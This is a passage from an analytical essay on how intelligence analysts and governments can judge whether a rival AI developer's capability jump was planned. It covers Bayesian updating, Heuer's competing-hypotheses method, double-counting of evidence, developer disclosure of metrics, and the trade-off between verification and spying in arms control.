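Suppose the analyst who gave a planned push a 26% probability learns that the developer's computing capacity had grown unusually fast. The probability of a push rises to 53%. If several rivals then match the gain within three months, it falls to 40%, slightly below the 43% probability of the trend, so she should not draw a conclusion from the first clue alone.

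### Evidence about hostile aims

Even strong evidence that a developer planned a breakthrough would not show what the plan was for. The best evidence of hostile aims would be a specific military use, but Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help a country protect its own networks or attack someone else's, so the skill is weak evidence of the developer's aim.

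It would be much more worrying if the developer had trained the model on control software that only a neighbour's power stations use. Suppose 30% of hostile programmes would do this and only 1% of other programmes would, perhaps because the neighbour had hired them to test its defences. An analyst who had put the chance of hostility at 10% should raise it to about 77% after learning of the training.

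Hiding information from a developer's own regulators is more suspicious than hiding it from competitors, because it has no ordinary commercial purpose. But the company may be concealing a safety failure or trying to avoid a delay, neither of which involves a foreign target. This evidence is also more about the company than the state. If a government were preparing an attack, its regulators might know about it, so neighbouring states shouldn't be reassured that the regulators were informed.

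A state that refuses inspections may have no weapons to hide, as Iraq's experience shows. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. It had obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The refusal was therefore poor evidence that Iraq had weapons, although it did intend to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

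How strongly a refused inspection suggests hostility depends on what the inspectors asked to do. Suppose 80% of hostile states and 50% of harmless ones would refuse to let foreigners search their laboratories. A refusal should then raise a 10% suspicion of hostility only to 15%. If inspectors from a neutral country asked only to count chips, 70% of hostile states might refuse but only 20% of harmless ones, and a refusal should raise the same 10% suspicion to 28%. A government that wants an informative answer should therefore make a request that a frightened but harmless rival could accept.

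### Comparing all the explanations at once

Analysts often choose the explanation that seems likeliest, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they find enough. Richards Heuer designed a procedure to prevent this and described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book for intelligence analysts. Applied to a capability jump, its eight steps are:

1. List all the reasonable explanations, with help from people who have different backgrounds. Include the possibility that the rival is deceiving you.
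2. List the evidence and assumptions that bear on them. Include anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and judge how well it fits each explanation.
4. Remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well, and reword the explanations if necessary.
5. Consider one explanation at a time, and try to disprove it.
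6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few most important pieces of evidence were wrong or the rival had planted them.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including the ones you think are wrong.
8. Decide in advance which future events would change your mind.

The third step matters most. Heuer compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness she has. He illustrates this with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement from Saddam Hussein was worthless because he might have made it whether or not he planned to retaliate. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would have been useful because they were more likely if he did. In AI, a minister's speech about winning the race is usually as uninformative as Saddam's statement, but the date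 a training run began may be useful, like the broadcasts.

Heuer also suggests noting how easily a rival could fake or hide each piece of evidence. A benchmark score is fairly easy to inflate by training towards the test. A year of electricity use at a large data centre would be harder to fake, although the electricity could have gone to answering customers' questions instead of training.

Heuer's method ranks explanations by the evidence against them, so it can rank a likely explanation too low. In the four-way update, the jump counted most heavily against the trend, because only 10% of on-trend models would score so high. The method would therefore put the trend last, even though it was still the likeliest explanation. Dhami et al. (2019) warn that the method can conflict with Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much likelier than others, as they do here.

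In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four invented tribes. Half of them had learned Heuer's method and had to use it, but their estimates were no more accurate than the others'. On average, the analysts' probabilities added up to about 165%. Adjusting them to add up to 100% cut the average error by about a third.

The experiment used one artificial task, and most of the analysts were fairly new to the job. The method might still help a team notice an explanation it had overlooked, but the experiment didn't test this. Heuer calls the ranking rough and says that analysts can put probabilities in the table instead of pluses and minuses. If they do this, start from sensible prior probabilities and make the results add up to 100%, they are using Bayes' rule with a useful checklist.

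### Counting the same evidence twice

One event may produce several of the indicators, as in the invented case of Velmark. Suppose an analyst learns that a developer's computing capacity grew unusually fast, that one of its teams stopped publishing while the company hired specialists, and that officials knew of the project before training began. According to the table, these signs are 3, 4 and 2.5 times as likely after a planned push as under the expected trend. Multiplying the ratios gives 30, which would raise the odds of a planned push over the trend from 5:7 to about 21:1.

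But perhaps the company had raised a large sum of money. It would then have bought chips, hired people to use them and talked to officials about electricity, whether or not it was aiming for this particular gain. For each explanation, the correct rule for two pieces of evidence, *A* and *B*, is:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

The analyst can keep the ratio of 3 for the chips, but she has to estimate each later ratio given the signs she has already counted. If, given the chips, 80% of developers making a push would hire and stop publishing, and so would 70% of those on trend, the second ratio is only about 1.1. If, given both earlier signs, 60% of developers making a push and 50% of those on trend would have told officials, the third is 1.2. The three signs together are about 4 times as likely after a push, so the odds should be about 3 to 1. That is still good evidence of a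 push, but far from the near-certainty of 21 to 1.

Repeated reports can make one piece of evidence look like several. A leaked chip order might appear in a newspaper, then in an allied agency's report, and then in a research institute's paper that cites both, but all three describe the same order. Spellman notes that people give repeated information too much weight, and can discount it properly only if they learn about the common source before they see the information. Once they have used it to interpret events, they find it hard to disregard. An agency should therefore trace each claim to its source before it shows the evidence to its analysts.

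Secrecy can also make one piece of evidence seem stronger. Spellman mentions anecdotal evidence that analysts value information more when it is more highly classified, even if it is no more relevant or reliable. Analysts may therefore give more weight to a stolen memo about a rival's ambitions than to a public training record that explains the jump.

### How a developer can make its progress easier to judge

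A developer that doesn't want its rivals to mistake ordinary progress for a secret programme can publish figures that show how its models improve. OpenAI published such figures for pretraining loss. It wants developers to share figures like these and agree on limits they will not pass until they can monitor their models better.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but objected to relying on loss because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. As IT之家 notes, a limit based on loss alone would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the loss figure once it became a target, or get around it by relying more on reinforcement learning. He preferred to combine measures, including capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company.

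Loss and capability scores are most useful together for judging the cause of a jump. If the score rises while the loss stays the same, the gain probably came from training after the base model was finished. If both improve, the developer probably has a better base model. Neither pattern shows whether the developer planned the gain, but each suggests which stage of training to examine.

Other figures give more direct evidence of what caused a jump. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la IA* (2026) describes three measurements that Anthropic published in September: how much of its AI research Claude does, how well the company supervises its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Since August, Claude had led 26% of the research and development work and contributed to more than 90% of it. During one week in July, 6% of the compute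 for AI research and development went to safety. If Claude's share of the work rose sharply before a jump, a rival would have some reason to suspect automation rather than a crash programme. But Anthropic produced the figures itself, and a company could easily pick a flattering week. Reports published on fixed dates, whatever the results, would be more convincing.

Outside evaluators can check what a company publishes. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said the company will also have evaluators working inside it. But a foreign government may not trust an evaluator from the developer's own country, especially if the company can remove findings from the report. It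 would have more reason to trust a team that both countries had chosen.

Governments can also try to verify how developers use their computing power. Outsiders can already estimate the size of some sites without permission. Epoch AI, for example, puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such an estimate can calm fears of a huge hidden project at one site, but it can't show what the chips are doing. Inspectors would need records of which jobs ran on the chips and for how long, and even those records would not reveal a better algorithm that needed few chips.

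### What disclosure gives away

The main argument against all this is that a rival can use the information for something else. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. In their model, one state might arm and another wants to be sure it doesn't. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and attack or arm. If no level of access meets both requirements, the states can't reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

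A developer's government might face these choices, again with invented numbers:

| Access for the rival | Chance of catching a forbidden training run | What else the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 30% | Where the data centres are |
| Counting chips on site | 60% | The layout and exact capacity of each site |
| Records of computing jobs | 80% | The size and timing of training runs |
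| Code and trained models | 95% | The methods themselves |

If the rival needs a 75% chance of catching a violation, it will insist on the computing records. The developer's government may accept that if it mainly fears losing its methods. If it fears an air strike or sabotage, it may refuse to let anyone count chips on site, which would rule out an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three periods. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, but Britain resisted them because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the time limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most American–Soviet agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The two countries agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they thought these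 would reveal little else.

The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases are important. But fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending. The governments also disagreed about many other things, and it is hard to know how many agreements they would have reached if inspections had been harmless.

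Large AI data centres are visible, like warships, but AI algorithms resemble cyber weapons, which Coe and Vaynman expect to be harder to limit because they look so much like civilian software. In their model, the faster a state can gain from cheating, the more closely its rival has to watch it. If AI research keeps speeding up, governments may therefore need more intrusive monitoring at a time when they also have more to hide.

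Better monitoring technology won't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can collect and process more information about whether a state is keeping an agreement, but may also give a rival more information about how to defeat that state. For example, an attacker could plan a strike using the same detailed map of a country's data centres that an inspector would use to plan a visit.

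Commercial secrecy is a separate problem, because the evidence that would best settle the question is often what developers most want to withhold. A loss curve shows competitors how far ahead a company is, but not how it got there. An account of which research ideas produced the gain would tell an analyst far more about whether the jump was planned, lucky or copied, but it would also be the "roadmap" that McCandlish gave as a reason for removing so much from METR's report.

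Developers can reduce this conflict by letting someone check the evidence without publishing it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* calls for "structured transparency", in which rivals verify agreed facts without seeing sensitive details. Evaluators acceptable to both sides could read a developer's records and answer only a few questions, such as whether the developer's compute grew unusually fast before the jump and whether the key idea came from a planned project. The rival would learn much of what it needs to judge the cause, but not the idea itself. The rival would still have to trust that the developer had shown the evaluators all its records.
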